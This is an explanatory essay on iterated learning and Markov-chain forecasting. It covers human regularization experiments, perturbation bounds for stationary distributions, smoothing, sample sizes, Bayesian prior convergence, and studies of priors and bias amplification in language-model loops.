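Ferdinand and colleagues, whose transition matrices came up earlier, studied why people regularize, or produce less variety than they observed. People may do so because keeping track of many things is a strain, or because they treat words differently from other material. The researchers crossed these two factors in four conditions. In marbles1, participants watched marbles of two colours being drawn from one container, and in marbles6 from six containers. In words1, they saw one object with two nonsense names, and in words6 six objects with two names each.

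After exclusions, 512 people took part online. The two single-item conditions had 192 people each, 32 for each of the six ratios from 5:5 to 10:0. The two six-item conditions had 64 people each, and each person saw all six ratios, one per item. Each six-item condition therefore produced 384 pairs of input and output ratios, although the six pairs from one person are not independent.

Each matrix needs eleven rows, from 0:10 to 10:0, and the researchers filled the missing five by mirroring the data. They had chosen at random which colour or word would be more frequent, so a person who saw 7:3 and produced 9:1 could also count as one who saw 3:7 and produced 1:9. They then smoothed each matrix by adding 1/121 to every cell and rescaling each row to sum to 1. This makes every transition possible, which guarantees a single stationary distribution. They found that distribution from the matrix's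 leading eigenvector and used its probabilities as weights to average the entropies of the eleven ratios.

The ratios that people observed had an average entropy of 0.67 bits. The table gives the entropy of what they produced and of the computed long run, with second eigenvalues from Ferdinand's thesis, which analyses the same experiment:

| Condition | People | Bits after one generation | Bits in the long run | Second eigenvalue |
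|---|---|---|---|---|
| marbles1 | 192 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| marbles6 | 64 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| words1 | 192 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.92 |
| words6 | 64 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.84 |

Marbles6 and words1, the two groups compared earlier, differ in the long run. A marbles6 chain has a completely regular ratio (10:0 or 0:10) about 40% of the time, and a words1 chain does about 80% of the time. The condition with the least variety also changes, from words6 after one generation to words1 in the long run.

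One reason is that words1 chains rarely leave the regular states. Both names were available as answers, but none of the 32 people who had seen only one name chose the other. Among the people who saw a mixture, roughly half reproduced it fairly faithfully and half regularized, so chains kept entering the regular states. For a chain to be regular 80% of the time, its average chance of leaving the regular states must be a quarter of its average chance of entering them. For it to be regular 40% of the time, the chance of leaving must be one and a half times the chance of entering.

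This doesn't show in the one-generation average because 10:0 was one of six starting ratios and counted for only a sixth of the result. In the long run, each row counts in proportion to how often the chain visits it. The two regular rows make up 80% of the words1 average, so they should get the most data. Currently, the words1 matrix gives a regular chain about an 8% chance of leaving, which comes entirely from the smoothing.

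To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers used a bootstrap, resampling the data behind each matrix 10,000 times, solving every resampled matrix, and taking the middle 95% of the answers as a confidence interval. The long-run intervals for marbles6 and words1 did not overlap, so the gap is unlikely to be due to who happened to take part. However, the bootstrap cannot measure the uncertainty in the chance of leaving in words1, because the 32 people behind that estimate all stayed and every resample therefore gives a chance of zero.

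Two nearly identical experiments in Ferdinand's thesis show how much small differences between matrices can change the long-run forecast. The experiment with blue and orange marbles had 192 participants, as did marbles1, and differed from it only in the colours and in how the answers were arranged on the screen. Entropy did not change significantly after one generation in either experiment, but the computed long-run entropy was 0.83 bits in the blue and orange experiment, where chains gathered around 5:5, and 0.61 bits in marbles1, where they gathered at the two extremes. Ferdinand had no confidence intervals for these forecasts, so the difference may be due to chance.

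The six-item matrices are also weak because they treat each item separately. Participants learned each ratio alongside five others, which would also change in a real chain, so the other five ratios are a hidden state. Ferdinand tested three of the 46,656 possible sets of six ratios. People who saw a 10:0 ratio for every item responded differently from those who saw 10:0 among mixed ratios, so Ferdinand suspected that the six-item matrices understate how strongly the regular states trap a chain.

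### Chains that researchers actually ran

Ferdinand and colleagues computed the long-run behavior without observing it. Reali and Griffiths (2009), in *The evolution of frequency distributions*, had already run real chains with a version of the words6 task, which Ferdinand and colleagues later adapted.

They began with a single generation of 30 students. Each student learned two names for each of six objects, hearing ten namings per object, and then chose a name for each object ten times. On average, the students seemed to copy what they had heard:

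| Times a name occurred in training, out of ten | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average times students chose it | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 3.6 | 4.7 | 5.0 |

Only 6 of the 30 students used a single name for every object. A line through these averages and their mirror images has a slope of 0.97 and a fixed point at five out of ten. Going by this line, the names would drift very slowly towards equal use.

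Reali and Griffiths then ran ten chains of five people, in which each person learned from the previous person's choices. By the fourth generation, every object in every chain had only one name. The line did not show this because some chains move towards one name and some towards the other, and these movements cancel out in the average. Average output also stayed close to the input in all four of Ferdinand's conditions, even though people in three of them clearly regularized. Of the 570 cases in which participants reduced the variety they had seen, 150 favoured the rarer variant.

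The computed long run for words6 correctly moves towards less variety, but it still contains 0.24 bits of variety, while the real chains had reached zero by generation four. The smoothing probably explains some of the gap, because it lets simulated chains leave the regular states more easily than real ones may. The hidden state could also explain some of it, since all six objects became regular together in the real chains. Both explanations suggest that the matrix makes the regular states too easy to leave. The comparison is loose, though, because one case used students and the other used online participants, and ten chains is a small sample.

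Reali and Griffiths ran ten more chains with coin flips to check that the procedure itself does not push every chain towards a single outcome. The first person in each chain saw nine flips of one kind and one of the other, which the experimenter produced by secretly switching to a two-headed or two-tailed coin. Each person then predicted ten more flips, and the next person saw a sequence with the same proportions. Nine chains moved towards an even split. In the tenth, the first person predicted ten tails, the next saw only tails, and the predictions stayed near the extreme. The researchers suggest that people who see only tails may conclude that the coin is biased, which would make 10:0 a very different starting state from 9:1. Because all ten chains began at 9:1, only one provided evidence about what happens at 10:0.

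## How errors in one generation grow in the forecast

In the two-state chain with a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the long-run share of models with the habit is 67%. If the true loss rate b is 0.02, the share is 50%, and if it is zero, the share is 100%. An error of one percentage point in one generation's measured loss rate therefore shifts the long-run share by 17 or 33 points. The same error has little effect when both rates are ten times higher. With a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, the share is again 67%, and changing b by 0.01 moves it only to 65% or 69%.

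### Why slow chains magnify errors

Let a and b be the estimated rates and p the long-run share they give, and let a′, b′ and p′ be the true values. Since p′ = a′/(a′ + b′),

p′ − p = [(1 − p)a′ − pb′] / (a′ + b′)

The numerator is how far the true rule would move the share from p in one generation. Under the estimated rule, the share would stay at p, so the numerator is the one-generation error at that point. The long-run error is therefore the one-generation error divided by a′ + b′, which is 1 minus the second eigenvalue. This division multiplies the error by 33 when the eigenvalue is 0.97 and by 3.3 when it is 0.70.

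Larger matrices behave in a similar way. Let P be the estimated matrix, P′ the true one, and π and π′ their stationary distributions. Schweitzer found an exact formula for the difference in 1968, and Kirkland, Neumann and Sze (2008), in *On Optimal Condition Numbers For Markov Chains*, give a short derivation. Because πP = π and π′P′ = π′,

(π′ − π)(I − P) = π′(P′ − P)

where I is the identity matrix. If the estimated chain converges to a single distribution, solving for the difference gives

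π′ − π = π′(P′ − P)(I + P + P² + P³ + …)

Each generation adds a new error, π′(P′ − P), and the powers of P describe what remains of the errors from earlier generations. The more slowly the chain converges, the more these errors accumulate.

A condition number κ turns this formula into a bound:

largest error in any long-run probability ≤ κ × largest error in any row

The error in a row is the sum of the absolute errors in its entries. For two states, *A Critical Account of Perturbation Analysis of Markov Chains* (Abbas, Berkhout and Heidergott, 2016) gives κ = 1/(2(a + b)), which is 16.7 for the slow chain above. An error of 0.01 in b changes two entries of a row, so the row error is 0.02 and the bound is 33 percentage points. The true error equals this bound when b′ is zero.

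In 2001, Cho and Meyer ranked eight of the many proposed condition numbers. Kirkland and colleagues later proved that the one used here is the smallest possible for this way of measuring errors. *Uniform Stability of Markov Chains* (Ipsen and Meyer, 1994) showed that the relevant ones are small multiples of each other, so the choice matters little in practice. All of them grow large when the second eigenvalue is close to 1, because some long-run probabilities must then be sensitive to small errors (Meyer, 1994, *Sensitivity of the Stationary Distribution of a Markov Chain*).

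The developer has to compute κ from the estimated matrix, so κ is uncertain too. In *Sensitivity and Convergence of Uniformly Ergodic Markov Chains*, Mitrophanov (2005) changed two entries of a three-state matrix by 0.012 each, which raised one version of the multiplier from 35 to 61.

Forecasts for early generations are safer. Mitrophanov proved that, if the starting distribution is known, the error grows at most in proportion to the number of generations and then levels off. In the two-state chain, an error of at most 0.01 in each rate causes an error in the share of at most

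0.01 × (1 − λⁿ)/(1 − λ)

after n generations, where λ is the second eigenvalue of the estimated chain. At λ = 0.97 this comes to 9 points by generation 10, 26 points by generation 50 and 33 points in the long run. At λ = 0.70 the error has almost reached its maximum of 3.3 points by generation 10.

A single multiplier can also be too pessimistic, because some entries of a matrix matter far more than others. Thiede, Van Koten and Weare (2014), in *Sharp entrywise perturbation bounds for Markov chains*, bounded how sensitive the long run is to the probability of moving from state i to state j. The sensitivity is the largest proportional change in any long-run probability per unit of change in that entry. It lies between 1/(2q) and 1/q, where q is the chance that a chain leaving i visits j before it returns to i.

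In the earlier example with weak and strong forms of a habit, a strong habit disappears in 2% of successors and a weak one in 40%. For these two entries, q is 0.02 and 0.6, so the limits on sensitivity are 50 and 1.7. If the loss rate for strong habits is really 3%, the long-run share of models with the strong form falls from 59% to 49%. If the loss rate for weak habits is really 41%, the share falls by less than half a point. The developer should therefore spend most of the runs on models with the strong form.

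### How many runs the forecast needs

Suppose a developer starts 100 runs from models without the habit and two gain it, then starts 100 runs from models with the habit and none lose it. The estimated gain rate is a = 0.02 and the estimated loss rate is b = 0, which give a long-run share of 100%. But if the true loss rate were 0.03, 100 runs would contain no losses about 5% of the time. The data are therefore consistent with any loss rate up to about 0.03, so at the estimated gain rate the long-run share could be from 40% to 100%.

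With 20 gains and no losses in 1,000 runs each, the upper limit on the loss rate falls to 0.003 and the range narrows to 87–100%. If an event never occurs in n runs, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n.

These ranges leave out the uncertainty in the gain rate. Two gains in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate from 0.24% to 7.0%, and at the low end the long-run share could be as small as 7%. With 20 gains in 1,000 runs, the gain rate lies between 1.2% and 3.1%, and the share could be as small as 80%.

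If the developer sees both gains and losses, and both are rare, the standard error of the long-run share is roughly

p(1 − p) × √(1/gains + 1/losses)

when the two starting states have equal numbers of runs. The precision depends on how many gains and losses occur, and a slow chain produces few of them. To know the 67% share to within 5 points either way, a developer needs about 240 gains and 120 losses. At a = 0.02 and b = 0.01 this takes about 12,000 runs from each starting state. At a = 0.2 and b = 0.1 about 1,000 are enough. Thousands of runs may be affordable for a text chain, but much less so for a retraining loop.

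The developer can use somewhat fewer runs by dividing them unequally between the starting states. For rare events, the best division makes the number of runs from each state inversely proportional to the square root of its exit rate. For example, if models lose a habit one hundredth as often as they gain it, models that start with the habit get ten times as many runs as models that start without it.

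### Changes too small to be significant

Suppose the developer tries a new filter and the number of losses rises from none in 100 runs to three in 100. At a gain rate of 0.02, raising the loss rate from zero to 0.03 lowers the forecast long-run share from 100% to 40%. A report might still describe the filter as having no significant effect, because Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two small counts, gives a p-value of 0.25, well above the usual threshold of 0.05.

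The same problem arises with numerical scores. Suppose each generation's average trait score is a linear function of the previous generation's score, with a slope of 0.97. Single runs scatter around this line with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a new filter adds 0.3 points per generation. The average of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.5 points, so the filter's effect would usually go undetected in one generation. In the long run, however, the filter raises the average score by 0.3/0.03, or 10 points. Even if the developer already knows the line without the filter exactly, an 80% chance of detecting the effect in one generation requires about 2,200 runs.

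The forecast depends on how large a change is consistent with the data, so the developer should apply the long-run formula to both ends of the confidence interval, even if the interval includes zero. A significance test is not enough for this because it only tests whether the data are consistent with zero change.

### How smoothing invents escapes

Smoothing a matrix gives every absorbing state a way out. Adding 1/121 to each cell of an eleven-state matrix and rescaling the rows, as Ferdinand and colleagues did, is the same as replacing each person, with probability 1/12, by someone who ignores the input and picks one of the eleven ratios at random:

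smoothed matrix = (11/12) × raw matrix + (1/12) × random choice

Imagine that the two completely regular ratios, 0:10 and 10:0, are truly absorbing, and that every mixed ratio has the same chance of becoming regular in one generation. All chains then end up regular. In the smoothed matrix, a regular chain has a 9/132, or 6.8%, chance of moving to a mixed ratio each generation, and the forecast changes accordingly:

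| True chance that a mixed ratio becomes regular | True long-run share of regular ratios | Share in the smoothed forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 47% |
| 10% | 100% | 61% |
| 30% | 100% | 81% |
| 50% | 100% | 87% |

Smoothing causes the largest forecast errors for slow chains. When real movement towards the regular states is rare, the false movement that smoothing adds in the opposite direction can exceed it.

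Smoothing also makes a chain look faster than it is, because it leaves the first eigenvalue at 1 and multiplies all the others by 11/12. The second eigenvalue of an eleven-state matrix smoothed this way is therefore at most 0.917, so every such chain seems to lose half its distance to the end state within 8 generations. The raw matrix for words1 has two absorbing states, since nobody who had seen only one name used the other. Its second eigenvalue is therefore 1, which smoothing lowers to 11/12, the 0.92 in the earlier table.

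Without smoothing, words1 chains would become completely regular if every mixed ratio can eventually lead to a regular one. The forecast of 0.16 bits of variety therefore comes from the smoothing. It could still be close to the truth, because even a 9% chance of leaving is compatible with all 32 people having stayed. The data do not settle whether any variety would remain in the long run.

The effect of the added number also needs to shrink as the data grow. Ferdinand and colleagues added theirs to probabilities, so the invented chance of leaving would have been the same with 32,000 people as with 32. *Mixing time estimation in reversible Markov chains from a single sample path* (Hsu, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2017) instead adds one imaginary observation to each row, spread evenly over the states. With eleven states, this creates a 2.8% chance of leaving an absorbing state after 32 observations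 and a 0.09% chance after 1,000. Adding one half to every count, as Geng and colleagues did, can have a much larger effect when there are many states. In a matrix of 100 states, it adds 50 imaginary observations to each row, ten times as many as the real ones in a row with five.

Smoothing is safest when used only to make the calculation run. If an important exit never occurs in the data, the developer can calculate the end state twice, once with the exit probability at zero and once at its upper limit. If the two results differ a lot, the forecast should show the difference.

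### Groups of states that rarely mix

A chain can appear to have settled long before it reaches its stationary distribution. This happens when the states form groups and the chain moves often within each group but rarely between them, so it stays in one group for a long time before leaving.

Suppose a model's rewrites are either neutral or cheerful. One neutral text in ten is slightly warm, and only these can turn cheerful, with a 1% chance per generation. The average probability that a neutral text turns cheerful is therefore 0.001. If a cheerful text turns neutral with probability 0.0005, two thirds of all texts are cheerful in the long run. But the gap between the current share and that long-run share takes about 460 generations to halve, and after 50 generations only 5% of the chains that started neutral have ever turned cheerful. Perez and colleagues found two clusters of positivity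 with some Llama models, but fifty generations are too few to tell whether these are permanent or temporary in this way.

One generation of data may not include any crossings between neutral and cheerful text either. If the developer starts 500 runs from typical neutral texts and 500 from typical cheerful ones, there is a 47% chance that no run crosses in either direction. The unsmoothed transition matrix would then have two recurrent classes, and so no unique end state.

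*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) showed how to simplify such systems. In the short run, each group behaves almost independently, and its states settle into stable proportions. Those proportions then stay nearly fixed while probability moves slowly between groups, so a small chain with one state per group describes the long-run behavior. According to *Stochastic Data Clustering* (2010), Simon and Ando wanted to predict an economy's long-run equilibrium from short-run observations alone.

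A developer can do the same with the rewrites. In short chains, a tenth of the neutral texts are slightly warm. If the developer starts 500 runs from these texts, about five should cross, and the chance that none do is below 1%. Multiplying the measured crossing rate of 1% by one tenth gives 0.001, the rate needed for the two-group chain. This works only if the developer knows where the crossings start.

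The simplification also requires the links between groups to be weak enough. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, related its accuracy to the strength of these links and to the properties of each group. There is no universal threshold for how weak the links must be, since, as *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (2020) points out, this can depend on every transition probability inside the groups.

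Larger training sets can make switches between languages too rare to observe. Chazelle and Wang (2016), in *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, studied idealised learners who see m examples of a language, work out how probable each possible language is, and adopt one at random according to those probabilities. They proved that the chance of switching from one given language to another in a generation falls at least exponentially as m grows.

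Suppose learners consider two dialects equally likely before they see any examples. One dialect uses a certain word 60% of the time and the other uses it 40% of the time. With m examples, the probability of switching dialects in one generation is at most ½e^(−0.02m), which is 7% for 100 examples and about 1 in 44,000 for 500. In 1,000 single-generation runs with 500 examples each, the chance of seeing any switch is at most 2.3%. A developer who saw none would probably conclude that both dialects are absorbing, meaning that chains never leave them, although in the long run chains spend half their time in each.

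### Estimating how slowly a chain mixes

Slow chains magnify errors, so a developer needs to know how slow a chain is. The mixing time is the number of generations after which the chain is close to its stationary distribution from every starting state. By the usual convention, "close" means that every set of states has a probability within 25 percentage points of its long-run value. For a = 0.02 and b = 0.01, the mixing time is 33 generations.

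Hsu and colleagues asked how well one can estimate this time from a single observed chain. They considered reversible chains, which in the long run move from any one state to any other as often as they move back. One of their proofs compares two chains with two states each. Both leave the common state with a small probability, say 1%, but one leaves the rare state with probability 99% and the other with probability 50%. A chain that starts in the common state has more than a 75% chance of staying there for its first 25 observations, and until it leaves, nobody can tell which chain it is. With more states, an accurate estimate may require seeing every state many times, and more times if the chain is slower.

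A developer who chooses the starting states avoids part of this difficulty. By starting a few dozen runs in the rare state, the developer could usually tell the two chains apart. Hsu and colleagues note that such resets make the problem much easier, but the developer still has to know that the rare state exists, and still needs many runs if its exit rate is very small.

Another of their methods is to observe the chain only every second, fourth or eighth step, doubling the interval until much of the chain's dependence on its previous observed state is gone. Suppose the second eigenvalue is 0.97, so the distance shrinks by 3% in each generation. A one-generation estimate that is off by one percentage point could give 2% or 4%, which makes the time scale uncertain by a factor of two. Over 16 generations, the distance shrinks by 39%, and an error of one percentage point in that figure puts the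 estimated rate per generation between 2.9% and 3.1%. For slow chains, measurements several generations apart can therefore be much more informative than the same number of one-generation measurements.

### An interval and a horizon

A forecast should give an interval for each generation of interest as well as for the long run. With two states, the developer can put the limits on a and b into the formula for the share after n generations. The lowest share comes from the smallest gain rate and the largest loss rate, and the highest share from the opposite combination. If no model has the habit at the start, the two experiments described earlier give:

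| Generation | 2 gains and no losses in 100 runs each | 20 gains and no losses in 1,000 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2–7% | 1–3% |
| 10 | 2–52% | 11–27% |
| 50 | 6–97% | 43–79% |
| Long run | 7–100% | 80–100% |

Each range combines two 95% limits, so it should contain the true share at least 90% of the time if the state is complete and the rule stays fixed. With 1,000 runs, the range is wider at generation 50 than in the long run. The long-run share depends on the ratio of gains to losses, and the absence of losses shows that this ratio is high. The share at generation 50 also depends on how fast models gain the habit, which is more uncertain.

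For larger matrices, Hsu and colleagues compute an interval for each long-run probability by multiplying an estimated condition number by the largest uncertainty in any transition probability. *Perturbation bounds and degree of imprecision for uniquely convergent imprecise Markov chains* examines another approach, which keeps a range of possible values for the transition probabilities and calculates the range of resulting distributions, both after a given number of generations and in the long run.

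The horizon is the last generation for which the interval is narrow enough to be useful. If the developer can accept an interval up to 20 points wide, the horizon is generation 3 with 100 runs from each state and generation 14 with 1,000.

Events that never occurred in the data also limit how far ahead a forecast is reliable. If none of n runs left a group of states, the chance of leaving could still be 3/n per generation. At that rate, about 10% of chains would have left after n/30 generations, 63% after n/3, and 95% after n. A developer who has seen no exits in 1,000 runs can therefore say that at least 90% of chains will probably still be in the group at generation 33. By generation 1,000, the share still in the group could be anywhere from about 5% to 100%.

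## Predicting the end state from the learner's built-in preferences

When a chain leaves a state too rarely for a developer to count the exits, theory may still predict the end state. In the example with two dialects, chains spend half their time in each because learners consider the dialects equally likely before they hear any examples. If learners initially gave one dialect a 70% chance, chains would spend 70% of their time in it, however rarely they switched. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) proves that, for any set of languages and any fixed amount of data, the share of time chains spend in each language matches the probability learners initially give it.

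The learners are Bayesian. Each starts with a prior, which gives a probability to every hypothesis the learner might adopt, such as every possible language. After seeing data, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior probability by its likelihood, the probability that the hypothesis would have produced those data, and rescales the results to sum to 1. These rescaled probabilities are the posterior. The theorem assumes that all learners share one prior, know the correct likelihoods, and adopt a hypothesis by sampling, picking each one with its posterior probability.

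The proof takes a few lines. Write P(h) for the prior and P(d | h) for the probability that a speaker of language h produces the data d. Suppose that the present speaker's language follows the prior. Language and data then have the joint probability P(h)P(d | h). The next learner keeps the data and draws a new language from the posterior P(h | d), so

P(next = h) = Σ P(h | d)P(d) = Σ P(d | h)P(h) = P(h)

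where the sums run over all possible data. The middle step is Bayes' rule, and the last holds because the probabilities of all data under one language sum to 1. The prior is therefore stationary, and an irreducible and aperiodic chain converges to it from any start. Statisticians run the same procedure deliberately, under the name Gibbs sampling, to draw from distributions that they cannot calculate directly. They redraw each part of a pair in turn, given the other part.

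The first learner's data affect the chain only once, while the prior affects it in every generation. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) confirmed the prediction in *Iterated Learning*, using people who learned a relation between two quantities from the previous person's answers. In a version that Chazelle and Wang describe, the first person saw points scattered around a falling line, and by the ninth repetition people were reproducing a rising one.

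### More data slows the chain without changing its destination

Suppose a word has two variants, and let x be the rate at which a speaker uses the first. A common prior for such a rate is the symmetric Beta distribution with density proportional to

[x(1 − x)]^(w/2 − 1)

The total weight w has the same effect as adding w imaginary examples, split evenly between the two variants, to the learner's real ones. With w = 1, the prior density peaks at proportions of 0 and 1, so the learner expects speakers to be fairly consistent. It assigns a 41% probability to either variant making up over 90% of uses.

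A learner who hears the first variant n times in N examples has a posterior with mean (n + ½)/(N + 1). Since n averages Nx,

average next x = (Nx + ½)/(N + 1)

Each generation therefore multiplies the average distance from an even split by N/(N + 1), which is the second eigenvalue:

| Examples per generation (N) | Average rate one generation after 90% | Second eigenvalue | Generations to halve the distance | Long-run chance that one variant has over 90% of uses |
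|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86.4% | 0.909 | 7 | 41% |
| 100 | 89.6% | 0.990 | 70 | 41% |
| 1,000 | 89.96% | 0.999 | 693 | 41% |

With 100 examples, the average moves by 0.4 points in one generation, while single runs scatter by about 4 points. A developer would need roughly 900 runs for an 80% chance of detecting the movement, compared with about 100 runs with 10 examples. The larger data set makes the learner appear to copy its data faithfully, although the chain still loses all information about its starting point.

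It may therefore be better to measure the learner with little data, where the prior has a visible effect, even if the real loop will use a lot. Suppose the developer measures the average next rate to within 0.4 points. At N = 10, this means the prior's weight is between 0.88 and 1.12. At N = 100, the weight could be anywhere from 0 to about 2. With a weight of 0, every chain ends with a single variant, and with a weight of 2, all rates are equally likely in the long run.

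Bravo-Hermsdorff (2023), in *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks*, estimated priors from single steps in much this way. More than 1,200 people saw part of a network, such as the friendships in a school class, and guessed the missing links. Each completed network, with some links hidden again, went to another person. Bravo-Hermsdorff then looked for the prior that made the guesses most probable, assuming that people are Bayesian learners and given what each person saw. In simulations, this recovered the true prior more accurately than the usual method of waiting for the chain to converge and counting responses, even in chains much longer than the mixing time. But the simulated learners met every assumption of the theorem, so the advantage depends on real learners being close to Bayesian.

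The prior also affects the speed of convergence. In the same work, a prior that treated every link as independent led to quick convergence, at a rate that depended only on the fraction of links hidden. Priors with two separate peaks produced mixing times that differed by orders of magnitude. Rafferty, Griffiths and Klein (2009) considered languages with n binary settings and showed that convergence takes a number of generations proportional to n log n, so twenty settings take about 2.6 times as long as ten.

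### Learners that do not sample

A learner could also compute the posterior and then use its mean, or choose the hypothesis with the highest posterior probability. With the same prior of weight 1 and 100 examples per generation, the results are:

| How the learner picks a rate | Average rate one generation after 90% | Long-run chance that one variant has over 90% of uses |
|---|---|---|
| Samples from the posterior | 89.6% | 41% |
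| Uses the posterior mean | 89.6% | about 20% |
| Takes the most probable rate | 90.4% | 100% |

Reali and Griffiths studied the learner that uses the mean. Blythe explains that it behaves like the random copier that sometimes switches variants. Here it copies with probability 100/101 and otherwise tosses a coin, which gives a nearly flat long-run density. The learner that takes the most probable rate has an absorbing state at each end, because if it hears only one variant, it settles on a rate of exactly 100% for that variant, and no later learner hears the other.

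After one generation, these averages differ by less than a point, but the scatter is more informative. If a developer trains many learners on identical data, those that sample will adopt different rates, and their outputs will have about twice the variance of outputs from learners that use the mean.

Maximising learners, which always choose the most probable hypothesis, can greatly amplify a weak built-in preference. Griffiths and Kalish give an example with two languages that apply one word to different sets of objects. The languages agree about half of all objects, speakers make errors 5% of the time, and each learner sees one object and hears whether the word applies. If the prior gives the first language 60%, sampling learners end up speaking it 60% of the time and maximising learners 95%. Maximisers adopt the favoured language whenever the object doesn't distinguish the two, which happens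 half the time, and they seldom switch away from it. Any prior above 50% and below 95% gives them the same end state.

In *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths used mathematical and computer models to show that transmission can magnify a very small bias towards regularity. *Simplicity and Specificity in Language* concludes that a near-universal feature of language need not reflect a strong constraint in the learner, because the strength of the constraint may be unrelated to the strength of the outcome.

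Maximisers don't always amplify the prior, however. In the example with two dialects, where speakers of one use a word 60% of the time and speakers of the other use it 40% of the time, suppose learners give the first dialect a prior of 51%. If they hear ten examples and maximise, they speak the first dialect 69% of the time in the long run, because they resolve every five-to-five tie in its favour. With eleven examples there are no ties, and the majority always outweighs such a weak prior, so the long-run share is 50%. Sampling learners would end at 51% in both cases. A developer who knows the prior but not how the learner chooses could therefore forecast too much amplification or too little.

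### Different learners and growing data sets

The theorem also fails if learners have different priors. Suppose each generation's learner is equally likely to be one of two kinds, both of which sample. One kind has a prior with mean 90% and weight 10, and the other has a prior with mean 10% and weight 1. A learner with weight w trained on N examples moves the rate a fraction w/(N + w) of the way to its own mean, so the prior with more weight has more influence. The long-run average rate is therefore above 50%, the average of the two means. The amount of data affects this long-run rate as well as the speed of drift. The rate is 62% with one example per generation, 78% with ten and 82% with a hundred.

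In *When extremists win*, Navarro, Perfors and colleagues (2018) found, in simulations and in an experiment with people, that the most strongly biased learners had a disproportionate effect on the outcome, which could differ from both the average prior and every individual learner's prior. A developer who alternates between two base models faces the same difficulty and would need to measure how strong each model's preferences are.

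People and language models may differ in how strong their priors are. In *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025), 15 people each played a communication game with Llama 3 70B, using invented words that both players could change. The resulting vocabularies were more like those of two human players than those of two models. This is consistent with people having stronger priors, but the players adapted to each other within one game, so it is only indirect evidence about chains.

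Larger data sets only slow the forgetting if their size stays fixed, but data sets that keep growing can stop it. Chazelle and Wang proved that the original language can survive indefinitely if the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the generation number. For two equally likely dialects with rates of 60% and 40%, their formula gives

examples in generation t = 100 × ln(80t)

if at least 95% of the learners in every generation are to speak the original dialect. This comes to 438 examples in generation 1, 668 in generation 10 and 1,129 in generation 1,000. The chance of a switch falls so fast that all the chances together add up to less than 5%. With 500 examples in every generation, switches would be very rare too, but their number would grow without limit and the chain would eventually forget its start.

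The required growth depends on how close together the hypotheses can be. The logarithmic schedule works for a finite set of distinct languages. For a continuous quantity with normally distributed noise, Chazelle and Wang needed data sets that grow slightly faster than the generation number, although logarithmic growth was again almost enough if learners picked their teachers at random from earlier generations. The rate x in the earlier example is also continuous. If its data set starts at ten examples and doubles each generation, 82% of the initial distance from an even split remains forever, whereas none of it remains if the size stays at ten, even though the first generation is identical in both loops.

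### Eliciting a language model's prior

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, applied the theorem to GPT-4. In-context learning means picking up information from the prompt while the model's weights stay fixed. In one task, they told GPT-4 a man's current age and asked it to predict his lifespan. A program then drew a new age at random between 1 and the prediction, and they asked again using that age. The predictions serve as hypotheses and the ages as data. If GPT-4 samples from a posterior, its predictions should converge to its prior for male lifespans.

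Each task used 100 chains of 12 steps. For six everyday quantities, including film takings and cake baking times, the most common answers matched the peaks of the priors that other researchers had elicited from people. In another task, GPT-4 saw ten coin flips and estimated the coin's chance of heads, and that estimate became the chance of heads for the next ten flips. The estimates gradually gathered near 0 and 1, as they would under a Beta prior with a weight below 2.

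The researchers estimated that chains converged after 1 to 11 steps, depending on the task. The one-step estimate for coins is doubtful because it comes from a rank test that mainly detects shifts up or down. The starting values, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, were already centred, and the learners' estimates spread from there towards both ends at once, which such a test can easily miss.

To check an elicited prior, Zhu and Griffiths asked GPT-4 for new judgments about how strongly a protein turns a gene on or off, then compared them with the predictions of Bayesian models that used different priors. For proteins that turn genes on, the correlation was 0.86 with the elicited prior and 0.85 with a uniform prior. For proteins that turn genes off, the elicited prior gave a higher correlation (0.79 versus 0.72) but a slightly larger typical error. The elicited prior therefore contains some information about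 GPT-4's other answers, but not much more than a prior with no preferences.

The set-up also suited the theorem, because a program generated the data by a known rule and GPT-4 only had to interpret them. In a text chain, the model writes the data itself, and nobody knows the likelihoods it assumes when it reads them.

### Amplification towards the peak of the prior

Also in 2024, Ren, Guo and colleagues reached a different prediction in *Bias Amplification in Language Model Evolution* by assuming that learners maximise. They proved that the learners eventually concentrate on a single hypothesis at a peak of the prior. If each generation also discards the hypotheses that fail some task, the chain goes to a peak among those that remain.

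The proof treats the loop as a version of expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data and choosing the parameters that best fit them. In the loop, a learner's output serves as the missing data. With enough examples, each new choice is at least as probable under the prior as the one before. Griffiths and Kalish used the same analogy but reached a weaker conclusion. With limited data, the chain keeps moving among hypotheses and only tends to stay near the peak, just as the maximisers spoke the favoured dialect 69% of the time. With a lot of data, the learner identifies its predecessor's hypothesis and copies it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that very large data sets make the chain slow. If the hypotheses are distinct, it may stop before it reaches the highest peak.

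Their argument that language models maximise, meaning that they choose the most probable hypothesis, has a similar weakness. It assumes that the prompt contains enough examples for the model to identify the hypothesis behind them, but a model that always does so cannot amplify its prior preferences. The prior matters when the examples leave some doubt, and a model that samples its answers might then reproduce the whole prior, as Zhu and Griffiths assumed, rather than just its peak.

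In their first experiment, a language model read examples of which objects switch on a light, wrote down a rule, and used the rule to produce new examples for the next copy of itself. Each rule marked five objects as "on", "off" or "undetermined", so there were 243 possible rules. Within six generations, the models' uncertainty about the rule fell almost to zero. This fits the theorem, but the researchers measured uncertainty after each model had read its examples, when a sampling learner could also be certain of a rule if the examples were clear enough.

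In a better test, the researchers planted a preference. They renamed one object "screen" and added a sentence to the prompt about turning off the screen after the experiment. They then chose starting examples that fit a rule in which the screen was "off" and a rule in which it was not equally well. Three of the four models ended with "off" in 70% to 90% of runs. The fourth, Mixtral-8x7B, did so in only 20%, below the one third expected if it had no preference among the three marks.

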